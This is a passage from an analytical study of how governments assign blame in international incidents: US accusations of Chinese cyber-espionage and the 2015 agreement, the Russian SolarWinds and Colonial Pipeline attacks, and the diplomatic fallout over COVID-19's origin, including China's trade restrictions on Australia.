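The thaw explains a good deal, especially why Moscow proposed a remedy instead of just complaining about its critics, but it doesn't explain when or why the voluntary guidelines became binding. Governments had shown no hurry to make them binding until fallout landed on Europe, and then did so in five months. Chernobyl probably turned the existing text into law sooner than politics alone would have, but contributed much less to its content.

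The demands themselves also mattered. After Chernobyl, Western governments asked Moscow for prompt warning of future accidents, which it could promise without giving up anything it valued. After Sverdlovsk, they were in effect asking it to confess to a secret weapons programme, which no Soviet leader did.

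## Cyber-espionage blamed on China and the agreement of 2015

After Sverdlovsk, the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking a treaty, and Moscow denied it for twelve years. In May 2014 the United States accused Chinese officers of hacking American companies to steal their secrets, and sixteen months later China's president promised in Washington that his government would not do this. This is probably the best case for the expectation that blame gives the accuser leverage, because the accusation was followed by a threat and then a concession. It is much less clear that the blame changed what Chinese hackers did. Three years after the promise, the United States used the same grievance to help justify tariffs.

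### Five officers and a suspended working group

American officials had complained about Chinese hacking for years before the public took much notice. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, which bought Mandiant after the 2013 report, describes the reaction. The heads of both congressional intelligence committees endorsed the findings, the Pentagon directly accused the Chinese military in its annual report to Congress, and China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Then Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about American surveillance, which greatly weakened the American complaint just as President Obama was preparing to raise it with Xi Jinping.

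A year later, on 19 May 2014, a US grand jury indicted five officers of Unit 61398 on 31 counts, the first American charges of this kind against state hackers. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, lists the victims as the steelworkers' union and five companies in nuclear power, metals and solar panels.

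Prosecutors had to show that the officers were spying for commercial advantage, and most of their examples link a theft to a business dispute or deal. Westinghouse was building four nuclear plants in China, and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company over technology transfer, when one of the officers allegedly stole its designs for the plants' pipework. SolarWorld lost thousands of files on its costs, cash flow and legal strategy at about the time the US Commerce Department found that Chinese rivals were selling solar products below fair value. The most telling allegation is that Unit 61398 assigned one of the officers to do programming work for a state-owned steel company, including building a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. The officers were in China and no trial followed, so these claims remained allegations.

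China answered the same day. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), a spokesman said that the charges rested on "deliberately fabricated facts" and that neither the government nor the military had ever stolen trade secrets online. He accused the United States of spying on Chinese companies, universities and officials. China also suspended the China-US Cyber Working Group, in which the two governments had been discussing these problems. The first diplomatic effect of public attribution was therefore to close a forum where they might have worked out common rules. A commentator in China Daily's *China slams indictments over cyber snooping* (2014) urged both sides to "stop finger-pointing" and agree on such rules.

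The two governments also disagreed about which kinds of espionage were wrong. Washington distinguished political and military espionage, which every country engages in, from theft for the benefit of individual companies. According to a Council on Foreign Relations review of 2014, there was no sign that Beijing would accept this distinction. Li Baodong, a Chinese vice foreign minister, rejected it in a speech that June and complained of double standards. At the end of 2014, it was reasonable to call the indictment a failure.

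### A sanctions order and an unblamed breach

Criminal charges could only reach the hackers, who had no reason to visit the United States. The White House's *Executive Order 13694* (2015), which Obama signed that April, was broader. It let the Treasury Secretary freeze the American property of people behind foreign cyber activity that posed a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The activity also had to have one of several purposes or effects, such as harming critical infrastructure, disrupting a network, or taking trade secrets for commercial advantage.

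The worst part for China was probably a separate clause that covered anyone abroad who knowingly received or used stolen trade secrets for commercial advantage, if the harm was serious enough. A state-owned company that had never hacked anyone could therefore lose its American assets and its dealings with American firms, and the Treasury did not have to warn it first. In Edwards and colleagues' terms, a large exporter is far more vulnerable to blame than five officers in Shanghai.

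Washington responded very differently to a much larger theft in the same months. Hackers had entered two systems at the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, and exposed data on more than 22 million people. The data included Social Security numbers, fingerprints, and the health and financial histories that people supply to get security clearances. Officials said privately that the forensic evidence left little doubt that China was responsible. According to The Daily Beast, the security firm CrowdStrike had also traced the breach to hackers affiliated with the Chinese government. China denied involvement (*US unlikely to blame China publicly over OPM data breach*, The Himalayan Times, 2015). By July the administration had decided not to accuse China publicly.

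SBS's *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*, a reprinted Washington Post report, gives officials' reasons for not publicly blaming China. A public case might have revealed how American intelligence knew who was responsible. More importantly, many of them regarded the breach as ordinary spying. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the CIA and the NSA, said that he didn't blame the Chinese and would have done the same "in a heartbeat". Another official asked whether China would start indicting NSA staff if the United States charged Chinese spies. The Daily Beast reported that timing also mattered, because China was taking part in the final talks on Iran's nuclear programme.

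The officials who chose not to blame China publicly for the theft of personnel records had little doubt that a rival state had committed a hostile act. Their response depended on the kind of act. They had also kept quiet when they traced a break-in at the White House and State Department to hackers associated with the Russian government. But Obama had quickly blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures, because officials considered that attack destructive and coercive. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, objected that silence about the personnel records would encourage more spying, since nobody would go to jail for it. One senior official said the government could still impose sanctions on China, publicly give other reasons for them, and tell Beijing privately that the breach was one of the real ones.

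### What the two presidents promised

By the end of August 2015, newspapers were reporting that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, Obama called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop". Around the same time, he told business leaders he was preparing measures to show that the United States was more than "mildly upset". A senior official told AFP, in a story carried by SecurityWeek, that "we expect to see action". Xi's state visit began on 24 September, and the agreement was announced the next day.

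According to The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. This central promise is narrow because it applies only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published practically the same wording in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015).

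That sentence does not cover private hackers unless officials knowingly support them, and Xi had told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people. It also does not forbid a government to steal weapon designs from a defence contractor for its own army, or to steal personnel files. The theft of personnel files that Washington had declined to blame on China would therefore not have broken the agreement. The Americans deliberately left out spying for state purposes because they wanted to continue it themselves.

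Both governments also agreed to answer requests for information and help about malicious cyber activity, to investigate cybercrime coming from their territory, and to report the results to each other. They would hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year to review how quickly and how well they responded, and set up a hotline for disputes that escalated. This gave them a more senior channel for handling incidents than the working group that China had suspended. Officials held the first meeting that December.

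The agreement barely fits the definition of joint limits. It restricts hacking for one purpose, but not hacking tools or hacking for other purposes. By Obama's account, the United States never spied for commercial gain, so it gave up nothing. The agreement had no inspectors and no procedure for deciding whether a theft had taken place. Enforcement depended on the American threat of sanctions, which Obama repeated at his joint press conference with Xi. He asked "are words followed by actions?" and said that he could apply sanctions to past as well as future cases, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Spetalnick and Martina (2015), in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*, gave the threat as much prominence as the deal.

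Xi did not admit that China had stolen commercial secrets. He said that China strongly opposed such theft and that Washington should raise its concerns through existing channels instead of politicising them. He could make a promise about future conduct without contradicting his government's past denials, so that promise was much easier to give than the confession that Washington had wanted from the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk. According to China's list of outcomes, the United States promised something in return, renewing its commitment to encourage exports of commercial high-technology goods to Chinese civilian users even though it had blamed China for stealing technology.

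### Counting intrusions

The best-known evidence on compliance came nine months later from FireEye, which reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found that these groups had broken into 262 networks between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations and 80 elsewhere. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that FireEye's monthly count of active break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. A FireEye analyst told FCW that the company had tracked about 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013. Only 13 broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% in two years and quoted security executives and government advisers who thought that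 China was keeping its word.

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, possibly because someone in Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassing news during it. Sanger (2016) reports in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye that the change was part of Xi's own programme at home.

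FireEye's figures come from its clients and its own sensors, so they probably miss break-ins at other companies. Victims often discover an intrusion only months later, so the count for early 2016 is probably too low. Hacking of companies also continued. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four firms involved in making semiconductors, though FireEye saw no data being stolen. Another group spent months inside an American technology company's network and collected data on navigation software, apparently to steal it.

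Whether that last case broke the promise depends on what the data was for. Navigation software is useful to both airline suppliers and missile designers, and FireEye conceded that it could not classify such thefts without seeing how someone used the results. A violation requires both a state's involvement and a commercial motive, and Rid and Buchanan explain that motive is the hardest part of attribution to settle with forensic evidence. The agreement's wording made it acceptable to both sides, but it also made breaches very hard to prove.

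The US government reached a harsher verdict in 2018. In August 2017, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) had opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows the United States to retaliate against unreasonable foreign trade practices. It concluded in March 2018 that China conducted and supported intrusions into American networks to get valuable business information. In a November update, USTR said this theft had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR: China hasn't stopped unfair actions*. It cited the security firm Carbon Black, which had found a sharp rise in attacks on manufacturers. USTR was making a case for tariffs, which is a reason to discount its judgement somewhat. But its findings contradict FireEye's less than they seem to, because FireEye's data ended in June 2016, and hacking that fell until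 then could easily have risen again by 2018.

In October 2018 the Justice Department charged Chinese intelligence officers and hackers over the theft of jet-engine technology, but the alleged intrusions ended in 2015, before the promise, so they are not evidence of whether China kept it. The charges of December 2018 are more damaging because they concern a campaign that allegedly continued into 2018. Prosecutors accused two members of a group known as APT10 of working with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The group allegedly broke into companies that run other firms' computer systems and used that access to get into the clients' systems. American officials said that this violated the 2015 commitment, but that accusation was also untested at trial.

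### Whether the blame worked

The decline began before the September 2015 agreement, which suggests that the agreement did not cause most of it. But it started at about the time prosecutors charged the five officers, so blame may have had an effect. Fourteen months after Mandiant exposed Unit 61398 in detail in 2013, FireEye's count was still above 70, so exposure by a company had no visible effect on the total. The indictment differed because it came from a government that could impose penalties, though the penalties in 2014 were still small.

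Xi's domestic reforms fit the dates about as well. He had been cracking down since 2012 on government and military units that used state resources for their own ends, and a unit that did programming on the side for a steel company is an obvious target for such a campaign. In February 2014 he took charge of a new body for internet security. The largest reorganisation, which put the military's cyber operations under a new Strategic Support Force, came on 31 December 2015, too late to have started the decline. FireEye attributed the decline to the reforms, the public exposure and the American pressure together.

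Evidence about the hackers' later targets does not clearly favour one explanation. The decline FireEye recorded covers the United States and 25 other countries, most of which had not threatened China, and this favours domestic reform. A researcher at the Russian firm Kaspersky Lab told Reuters (2016) about a burst of new spying on Russian government agencies and technology firms, and on targets in India, Japan and South Korea. One group had apparently stopped attacking the American energy sector and turned to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and former Soviet republics. This shift could mean that hackers were avoiding the one country with a sanctions order, or that their new commanders wanted military and political intelligence instead of industrial secrets.

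The hackers may instead have become harder to detect. FireEye described one group that replaced its exposed tools after a report in late 2014, partly with versions designed to avoid detection, and in 2016 it described the threat as smaller but more focused. The APT10 charges strengthen this suspicion, because intruders who come in through a trusted supplier are easy to miss. Still, stealth probably doesn't explain most of a 90% fall in detected intrusions, since security firms could still see some of the groups. Kaspersky detected Chinese-speaking groups at work in Russia, and FireEye kept tracking one group that didn't change its tools between mid-2014 and June 2016. FireEye also found no coordinated change in tactics, which an order to hide would presumably have produced. That finding also counts somewhat against a single order to stop.

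Neither military reform nor stealthier hacking explains why China made the promise. In June 2014 a Chinese vice minister rejected the distinction between commercial and political spying, but in September 2015 Xi accepted it in a published text. The most natural explanation is the threat of sanctions in the weeks before Xi's state visit, along with his wish for the visit to succeed. So pressure probably produced the promise and may have produced some of the restraint. But the Chinese government had its own reasons to rein in freelance hackers and had to give up little, so the promise was much easier to get than a concession on something China wanted to keep.

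### From a promise to tariffs

The Trump administration took up the complaint about hacking as part of a broader case against Chinese economic policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Tricks of the Trade* sets out the legal findings, which included cyber intrusions and China's support for buying American companies to obtain their technology. USTR estimated the harm from all the practices together, not hacking alone, at $50 billion a year or more. USTR's *President Trump Announces Strong Actions to Address China's Unfair Trade* (2018) announced the remedies Trump ordered, including 25% tariffs and a case at the World Trade Organization. China retaliated with its own tariffs.

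Within months, the United States tightened controls on high-technology exports, ending its 2015 promise to encourage them. In August 2018 Congress passed a law requiring the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies and control their export. In October the Commerce Department cut off a Chinese memory-chip maker, Fujian Jinhua, from American suppliers. The company was accused of benefiting from designs stolen from the American firm Micron, allegedly by insiders rather than military hackers. In November the department listed artificial intelligence among the technologies it might control under the new law.

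This sequence suggests that a finding of blame does not determine the remedy. In both 2015 and 2018 the American government believed that China was deliberately stealing technology for its companies. Obama used that belief to get a joint promise, while Trump used it to justify trade barriers. Politics explains part of the difference, as the sceptic would expect, since Trump had campaigned on tariffs against China well before USTR began its investigation. But Obama had also been ready to impose sanctions, and might have done so if Xi had refused.

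The promise also made later thefts of trade secrets evidence of bad faith, since Beijing had made no such commitment to Washington before 2015. The Section 301 report, in an extract reproduced by the USC U.S.-China Institute, lists China's commitment to refrain from state-sponsored cyber theft alongside the commitments about technology transfer that it had made on at least eight occasions since 2010. In the terms of the worked game, the agreement gave the United States a way to learn whether its rival kept its word, and by 2018 American officials had decided that it did not. They have since made similar accusations about AI models, and they trust Beijing's promises less than Obama did in 2015.

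## SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline: state and criminal attacks from Russia, 2020–2022

Two American presidents blamed the same culprit for Chinese hacking, but one made a deal and the next imposed tariffs. Two attacks from Russia allow nearly the opposite comparison, because the same president dealt with the same rival state but blamed different culprits. In December 2020 it emerged that intruders had used software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company, to get into American government networks. The Biden administration blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and responded in April 2021 with sanctions and expulsions. In May a gang's attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast. The administration blamed criminals living in Russia, said it had no evidence that the Russian state was involved, and raised the matter at a summit with Russia. Biden had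 proposed that summit about three weeks before the pipeline stopped, which is the main reason to doubt that the change of culprit explains the change in response.

### Punishing the SVR

The SolarWinds intruders hid their code in updates to Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their networks. They got into nine federal agencies and 100 companies, according to Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021). In January 2021 the outgoing Trump administration judged that the operation was "likely of Russian origin". On 15 April the Biden administration attributed it with "high confidence" to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

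The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) lists the penalties. The Treasury sanctioned six Russian technology companies that supported the intelligence services' hacking, and the State Department expelled ten people from the Russian mission in Washington. American financial institutions could no longer buy new rouble bonds directly from the Russian state. Earlier sanctions had covered only bonds in other currencies, which left out more than 80% of the state's bond issues. The administration was also considering restrictions on technology from companies that operated in Russia or relied on staff there. These would have resembled export controls, but for technology entering the United States.

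In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), a reporter asked why the operation deserved punishment when the United States also spies on foreign networks. The same concern had helped keep Obama's officials quiet about the theft of federal personnel records in 2015. An official gave three reasons. First, the operation was very broad, giving the SVR the ability to spy on or disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems. Second, an intruder can switch from spying to sabotage faster than a defender can react, which worried the administration "given the history of Russia's malicious activity in cyberspace". Third, private companies had to bear most of the cost of cleaning up. Because the second reason depends on the intruder's record, the same access might have alarmed Washington less if a state with a milder record had gained it. Similarly, the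 defender in Baliga and colleagues' model is more inclined to suspect a state it already considers a likely attacker.

The April package also punished Russia for interfering in the 2020 election, and part of it concerned Crimea, so it does not show clearly how the United States responds to hacking alone. American intelligence agencies believed, with only "low to moderate confidence", that Russian officers had encouraged Taliban attacks on American troops. Trying to get soldiers killed is worse than spying, yet officials said that they were not tying any of the penalties to it and had raised it with Moscow through diplomatic, military and intelligence channels. The most likely explanation is that the evidence, which came partly from detainees, was weaker than the evidence for the hacking.

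Blaming Russia led the United States to both punish it and seek talks. Officials called the sanctions proportionate and said several times that they did not want to escalate. Biden had telephoned Putin earlier that week to warn him that penalties were coming, and had proposed a meeting in a third country in the same call.

### A crime from Russian territory

The Colonial attack used ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until they pay. The company halted the whole 5,500-mile pipeline for the first time in its history, and drivers queued for petrol across the Southeast. According to an Associated Press report carried by TribLive, the pipeline supplies roughly half the East Coast's fuel, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, much of which American authorities later recovered.

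Attribution took days this time. On 10 May the FBI blamed a gang called DarkSide, and Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian state was involved but some evidence that the attackers were in Russia, according to the security news site The Record. Three days later he went further, citing the FBI's report and saying "we do not believe" the Russian government was involved (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on the Colonial Pipeline Incident*, 2021).

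In law, the SVR's hacking counts as Russia's own act, but a gang's does not unless the state is behind it. Likewise, the fictional blackout would not count as the rival's act if criminals had rented the servers in its territory for their own purposes. The injured state could still complain that the rival knew about the criminals and left them alone. This is close to the negligence reading, though knowingly sheltering a gang is worse than carelessness.

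It is also a weaker complaint in law, as Biden's own words suggest. He told reporters he was "working to get to the place" where there was "sort of an international standard" that governments act against criminal enterprises they know about on their territory. He presented this as a rule he wanted, and said he expected to discuss it with Putin.

Some of the response didn't depend on who the culprit was. On 12 May Biden signed an executive order to improve federal computer security. Officials had already announced in April that such an order was coming, because SolarWinds had exposed weaknesses in government networks.

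### The Geneva list and the experts

Biden and Putin met in Geneva on 16 June. According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Press Conference* (2021), Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure, from energy to water systems, that should be off limits to attack "by cyber or any other means". They agreed that experts from both countries would work on "specific understandings about what's off limits" and follow up on individual cases. Putin had therefore agreed only to discuss the American list. The expert talks produced no published text comparable to the nearly identical sentences on commercial theft that the United States and China had published in 2015.

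Biden made two arguments to Putin. The first was a threat that the United States would "respond with cyber" if Russia violated the basic norms, though later in the press conference he said he had made no threats, only "simple assertions". The second was an appeal to a shared hazard. He asked how Putin would feel if ransomware hit the pipelines from Russia's oil fields, and Putin said it would matter. Biden thought this had made an impression on the Russian delegation as well. But the question was hypothetical, because Russian-speaking gangs mostly attacked foreigners. In the terms of the worked game, he was trying to persuade Putin that tolerating the gangs hurt Russia more than it seemed to, and there wasn't much evidence for that yet.

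Putin denied that his government was involved in the Colonial attack, according to S&P Global's *Biden tells Putin to keep cyberattacks off energy, critical facilities* (2021). Washington had said the same, so he could agree to talks without admitting anything.

Just over two weeks later, over the 4 July weekend, ransomware spread through a remote-management tool made by Kaseya, a Florida company, and hit up to 1,500 businesses worldwide. REvil, a gang based in Russia, claimed responsibility and demanded $70 million, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Biden telephoned Putin on 9 July. He told reporters afterwards that he expected Russia to act against ransomware from its soil "even though it's not sponsored by the state" (pool report, American Presidency Project, 2021). Asked whether it made sense to attack the servers that the gangs used, he said yes.

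The two governments disagreed about whether Washington had asked for help. The Kremlin said it had received no requests from American agencies in the previous month, while an American official said there had been "multiple, specific requests for action", according to the BBC's *Biden vows US action over Russian cyber-attacks*. Incident channels are meant partly to prevent such disputes.

By October the experts had met several times. In the American Presidency Project's *Background Press Call on the Virtual Counter-Ransomware Initiative Meeting* (2021), an official described "frank and professional exchanges", said the United States had passed on information about criminals in Russia, and credited Moscow with "some steps", which the official would not identify. The official also said the head of FireEye had noticed a lull among some of the most damaging gangs, but declined to guess why. The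 FBI's deputy director saw "no indication" that Russia had acted against ransomware groups, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why the United States Should Have Invited Russia to Join the Counter-Ransomware*. Washington had left Russia out of a meeting of more than 30 governments on ransomware that month. An official attributed this to scheduling, logistics and other constraints, and added that the two governments were still discussing ransomware in their own channel.

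Meanwhile, the United States and its partners acted against REvil themselves, breaking into the gang's systems and forcing it offline. On 8 November the Justice Department unsealed charges against two alleged members and announced that it had recovered about $6 million (Alperovitch and Ward 2021, *REvil Is Down*). The gang was already in trouble before Russia made any arrests.

### Cooperation or a bargaining move

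On 14 January 2022 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, announced that it had arrested 14 alleged members of REvil. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2022), officers searched more than two dozen addresses and seized 426 million roubles, more than $600,000, 500,000 euros and 20 expensive cars. The FSB said it had acted at the request of American authorities, who had identified the gang's leader.

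The White House treated the arrests as a diplomatic success. In *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), an official attributed them to the channel the two presidents had set up, and said one of the men was responsible for the attack on Colonial. The official added that "in our mind" the arrests had nothing to do with Ukraine, but would not speak to the Kremlin's motives.

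Others linked the arrests to Ukraine. Russia had about 100,000 troops near the Ukrainian border, and hackers defaced Ukrainian government websites just as the FSB announced the arrests. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, called them "ransomware diplomacy" and took them as an offer to keep helping with ransomware if the United States did not impose severe sanctions over an invasion. Kevin Breen of the security company Immersive Labs also thought the timing was significant and that the arrests were probably part of a wider negotiation. Nextgov's *Biden Official Credits Diplomacy With Russia for Arrest of Colonial Pipeline Hacker* (2022) reported that some observers thought Russia could have made the arrests months earlier.

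These accounts conflict less than they seem to. American information probably influenced whom the FSB arrested, and the crisis probably influenced the timing. Russia could use the arrests as a bargaining chip only because Washington had spent seven months saying how much it wanted them. Still, they were a small concession to offer in exchange for avoiding sanctions over a war, and the White House official repeated the threat of "severe costs" in the same call.

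If the arrests were the start of real cooperation, prosecutions should have followed, but Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, before anyone could find out much. In April Oleg Khramov, who led the Russian side of the experts' group, said that the White House had withdrawn and closed the channel, according to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. He also said the two sides had exchanged lists of critical infrastructure, and that Russia had sent proposals for protecting it after the arrests. This Russian account leaves out the obvious reason for the closure, the invasion.

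The case against the suspects then shrank. In May 2022 a defence lawyer blamed the stalled prosecution on a lack of American cooperation, according to CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a 'dead end,' Russian media reports* (2022). By early 2023 investigators had accused eight men of just two thefts, with no identified victims or stated damage, according to a Kommersant report reproduced in translation in Dissent's *The FBI tried in vain* (2023). Four received sentences of four and a half to six years in October 2024. The other four got five years in June 2025 but were released because of the time they had already spent in custody. Their convictions were for payment-card fraud and were unrelated to REvil's big ransomware attacks, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025).

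That outcome fits the sceptics' view but doesn't prove it. The victims and much of the evidence were in the United States, so closing the channel made the cases harder for Russian prosecutors to pursue, though it also gave them a convenient excuse. In any case, the talks had produced little beyond some shared information, two lists, and arrests that led to no known conviction for the attacks Biden had complained about.

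### How much the culprit explains

The attacker's identity probably affected the American response somewhat. The pipeline attack did more visible harm to ordinary Americans than SolarWinds, but Washington punished Moscow for SolarWinds and only pressed it over the pipeline, so the severity of the harm cannot explain the difference. Obama's officials had followed a rule of tolerating espionage and publicly blaming destructive attacks, but that cannot explain it either, because following the rule would have led to the opposite responses. It is also hard to imagine Biden setting up a joint group on ransomware in June if the FBI had told him in May that the SVR had cut off the East Coast's fuel.

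But the two responses overlapped considerably. Biden paired sanctions with an invitation to a summit in April, and talks with the threat of a US cyberattack in June and July. The finding that criminals had attacked Colonial Pipeline cannot have caused the summit, because Biden had already proposed it. The finding did give the summit a topic, and it gave Biden a demand that Putin could meet by arresting some criminals, without confessing to anything.

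The order of events may also have mattered. By May 2021 the administration had just imposed a large set of penalties on Russia and had said it wanted to get off "the ladder of escalation", so it had reason to welcome the finding that criminals had carried out the next attack. There is no sign that this influenced the FBI, but the finding was easier to accept than it would have been in a crisis. If the pipeline had been attacked in February 2022, with Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border, officials would presumably have looked much harder for a link to the Kremlin.

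The state of U.S.-Russian relations also decided how the talks ended. Nobody accused Russia of a new ransomware attack in March 2022, and the arguments for an agreement on infrastructure were as good as they had been in Geneva. Khramov said in December 2025 that the group had not met for more than three and a half years, but that work against cybercriminals could resume under a 1999 legal assistance treaty if Washington wanted it, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025).

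## The dispute over the origin of COVID-19

Doctors in Wuhan, China, found the first known cases of COVID-19 in December 2019, and the disease went on to kill millions of people worldwide. Seven years later, scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus, SARS-CoV-2, reached people from an infected animal or through a research accident. American officials, by contrast, named the culprits behind SolarWinds and the pipeline attack fairly quickly and with reasonable confidence. The COVID-19 case therefore shows the effects of blame when nobody can settle the facts.

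Critics blamed China for concealing the outbreak and for causing it, and only the second charge depends on where the virus came from. Chinese officials withheld information in the first weeks. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues, and the government did not confirm until 20 January 2020 that the virus spread between people. The second charge is that a Chinese laboratory started the pandemic through carelessness. Both charges accuse China of negligence. The claim that the pandemic was a hostile act has had almost no official support. According to ODNI (2023), a report by the office that coordinates American intelligence, every US agency judged that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon.

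An animal origin looks more like a shared hazard than a laboratory leak does, because viruses can pass from animals to people in many countries. But an animal origin could also involve negligence, since China still let traders sell live wild animals in city markets after SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease, emerged from that trade in 2002. Laboratories in several countries also do risky work on viruses, so governments could have treated a leak in Wuhan as a warning to all of them.

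### Two arguments over wording

Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, hosted a video meeting of the G7 foreign ministers on 25 March 2020. He wanted a joint statement that called the disease the "Wuhan virus", but the others would not agree, so the ministers issued none, according to Associated Press' *G-7 foreign ministers spar over coronavirus amid pandemic* (2020). BuzzFeed News, whose reporters saw an early American draft, reported that the draft used the name throughout and cited China's own account that the outbreak began in Wuhan. Pompeo was also responding to a Chinese official who had blamed American troops for bringing the virus into China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pompeo attacks 'Wuhan virus' disinformation campaign at G7* (2020).

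This failure probably did little practical harm. The G7's finance ministers had agreed on a joint statement the day before, and the foreign ministers still settled on a set of priorities. Global Affairs Canada's *Readout* (2020) reported that they stressed their commitment to strengthening the response of the United Nations and the World Health Organization (WHO). The day after the foreign ministers met, the leaders of the larger G20, including Trump and Xi, issued their own statement. The quarrel over the name mostly divided Washington from its allies.

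The UN Security Council took much longer to get past the dispute. On 23 March the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global ceasefire so that countries at war could deal with the pandemic. The Council endorsed it only on 1 July, 100 days later, in Resolution 2532. According to a legal note on the text, *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2532*, the United States objected to any mention of the WHO, even an indirect one, and China objected to an American reference to states' commitments to transparency and accountability. The members then dropped both, and the resolution passed by 15 votes to none (UN Security Council, 2020). SABC News, South Africa's public broadcaster, pointed out that the final text does not name the WHO but cites a General Assembly resolution, adopted by consensus on 2 April, that does.

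China's ambassador called the vote a victory for multilateralism and complained of a "certain council member" with a unilateral stance, according to Belt and Road Portal's *Security Council resolution on COVID-19 is victory of multilateralism* (2020). The resolution called for a pause in fighting of at least 90 days, but a month later Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020) found that the appeal had failed. A faster vote might have helped, since rebels in Colombia and the Philippines had declared ceasefires in the spring and ended them before the Council voted, but they may well have ignored an earlier resolution too. Pavone (2021), in *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, blames an exhausting negotiation for the "extreme delay". By contrast, in September 2014, when no great power was accused of anything, the Council unanimously passed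 a resolution on Ebola that referred freely to the WHO.

### Leaving the WHO

Trump suspended American payments to the WHO in April 2020. In May he said the United States would leave, accusing the organisation of being "China-centric" and spreading Chinese disinformation, which the WHO denied. His government gave formal notice in July. Joe Biden cancelled the notice on his first day in office, and Trump restarted the process on his first day back, in January 2025, citing the WHO's handling of the pandemic and what he called unfair American payments. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026 (*WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, 2026, a Rebel News article hostile to the WHO).

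The complaint had some substance. WHO leaders publicly praised China's openness in January 2020, but leaked recordings later showed that WHO officials were privately frustrated by how little China was telling them. The WHO cannot force a government to hand over data or admit inspectors, so it had reason to flatter a government whose cooperation it needed. The U.S. withdrawal did not fix that weakness, and it took the United States out of the main forum where it could demand earlier warnings from China, which a government that blames negligence should want.

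Trump disliked international bodies before the pandemic. He had already announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, UNESCO and the UN Human Rights Council. In February 2020, when he was still praising Xi's handling of the virus, his budget proposed cutting the American contribution to the WHO by about half. The dispute with China probably led him to decide to leave the WHO rather than only cut its funding, but a president who valued the organisation could have made the same accusations without leaving.

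### What Australia's call for an inquiry cost

On 19 April 2020 the Australian foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent international inquiry into the origin and early handling of the outbreak. She did not accuse China of causing it, but Beijing reacted as if she had. A week later the Chinese ambassador suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian beef and wine, and that students might stay away from Australian universities. China then imposed trade restrictions over about seven months.

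| Australian export | Chinese restriction | When China lifted it |
|---|---|---|
| Barley | Duties of 80.5% from May 2020 | August 2023 |
| Wine | Provisional duties from November 2020, then 116.2% to 218.4% from March 2021 | March 2024 |
| Beef | Suspension of individual abattoirs, starting with four in May 2020 | The last suspensions in December 2024 |
| Coal | Unofficial ban from late 2020 | Early 2023 |
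| Live lobster | Effective halt from November 2020 | December 2024 |

China never described these restrictions as penalties for the inquiry call. It said the barley and wine duties were a response to unfair pricing and subsidies, and it had opened the barley investigation in November 2018, well before the pandemic. Relations were already poor by then, because Australia had passed laws against foreign interference and barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks. In November 2020 the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances, and the call for an inquiry was only one of them. Still, the ambassador had threatened a boycott in direct response to Payne's proposal, and the first restrictions followed within a month. The call probably determined the timing of the restrictions and some of their severity.

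The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, approved a version of the inquiry on 19 May 2020, the day the barley duties took effect. The European Union drafted the resolution and more than 100 countries backed it. China supported it too, although it had punished Australia for proposing roughly the same thing. Xi had told the Assembly on 18 May that he favoured a comprehensive WHO-led review once the pandemic was under control. China's embassy in Canberra said it was "a joke" to call the vote a vindication of Australia.

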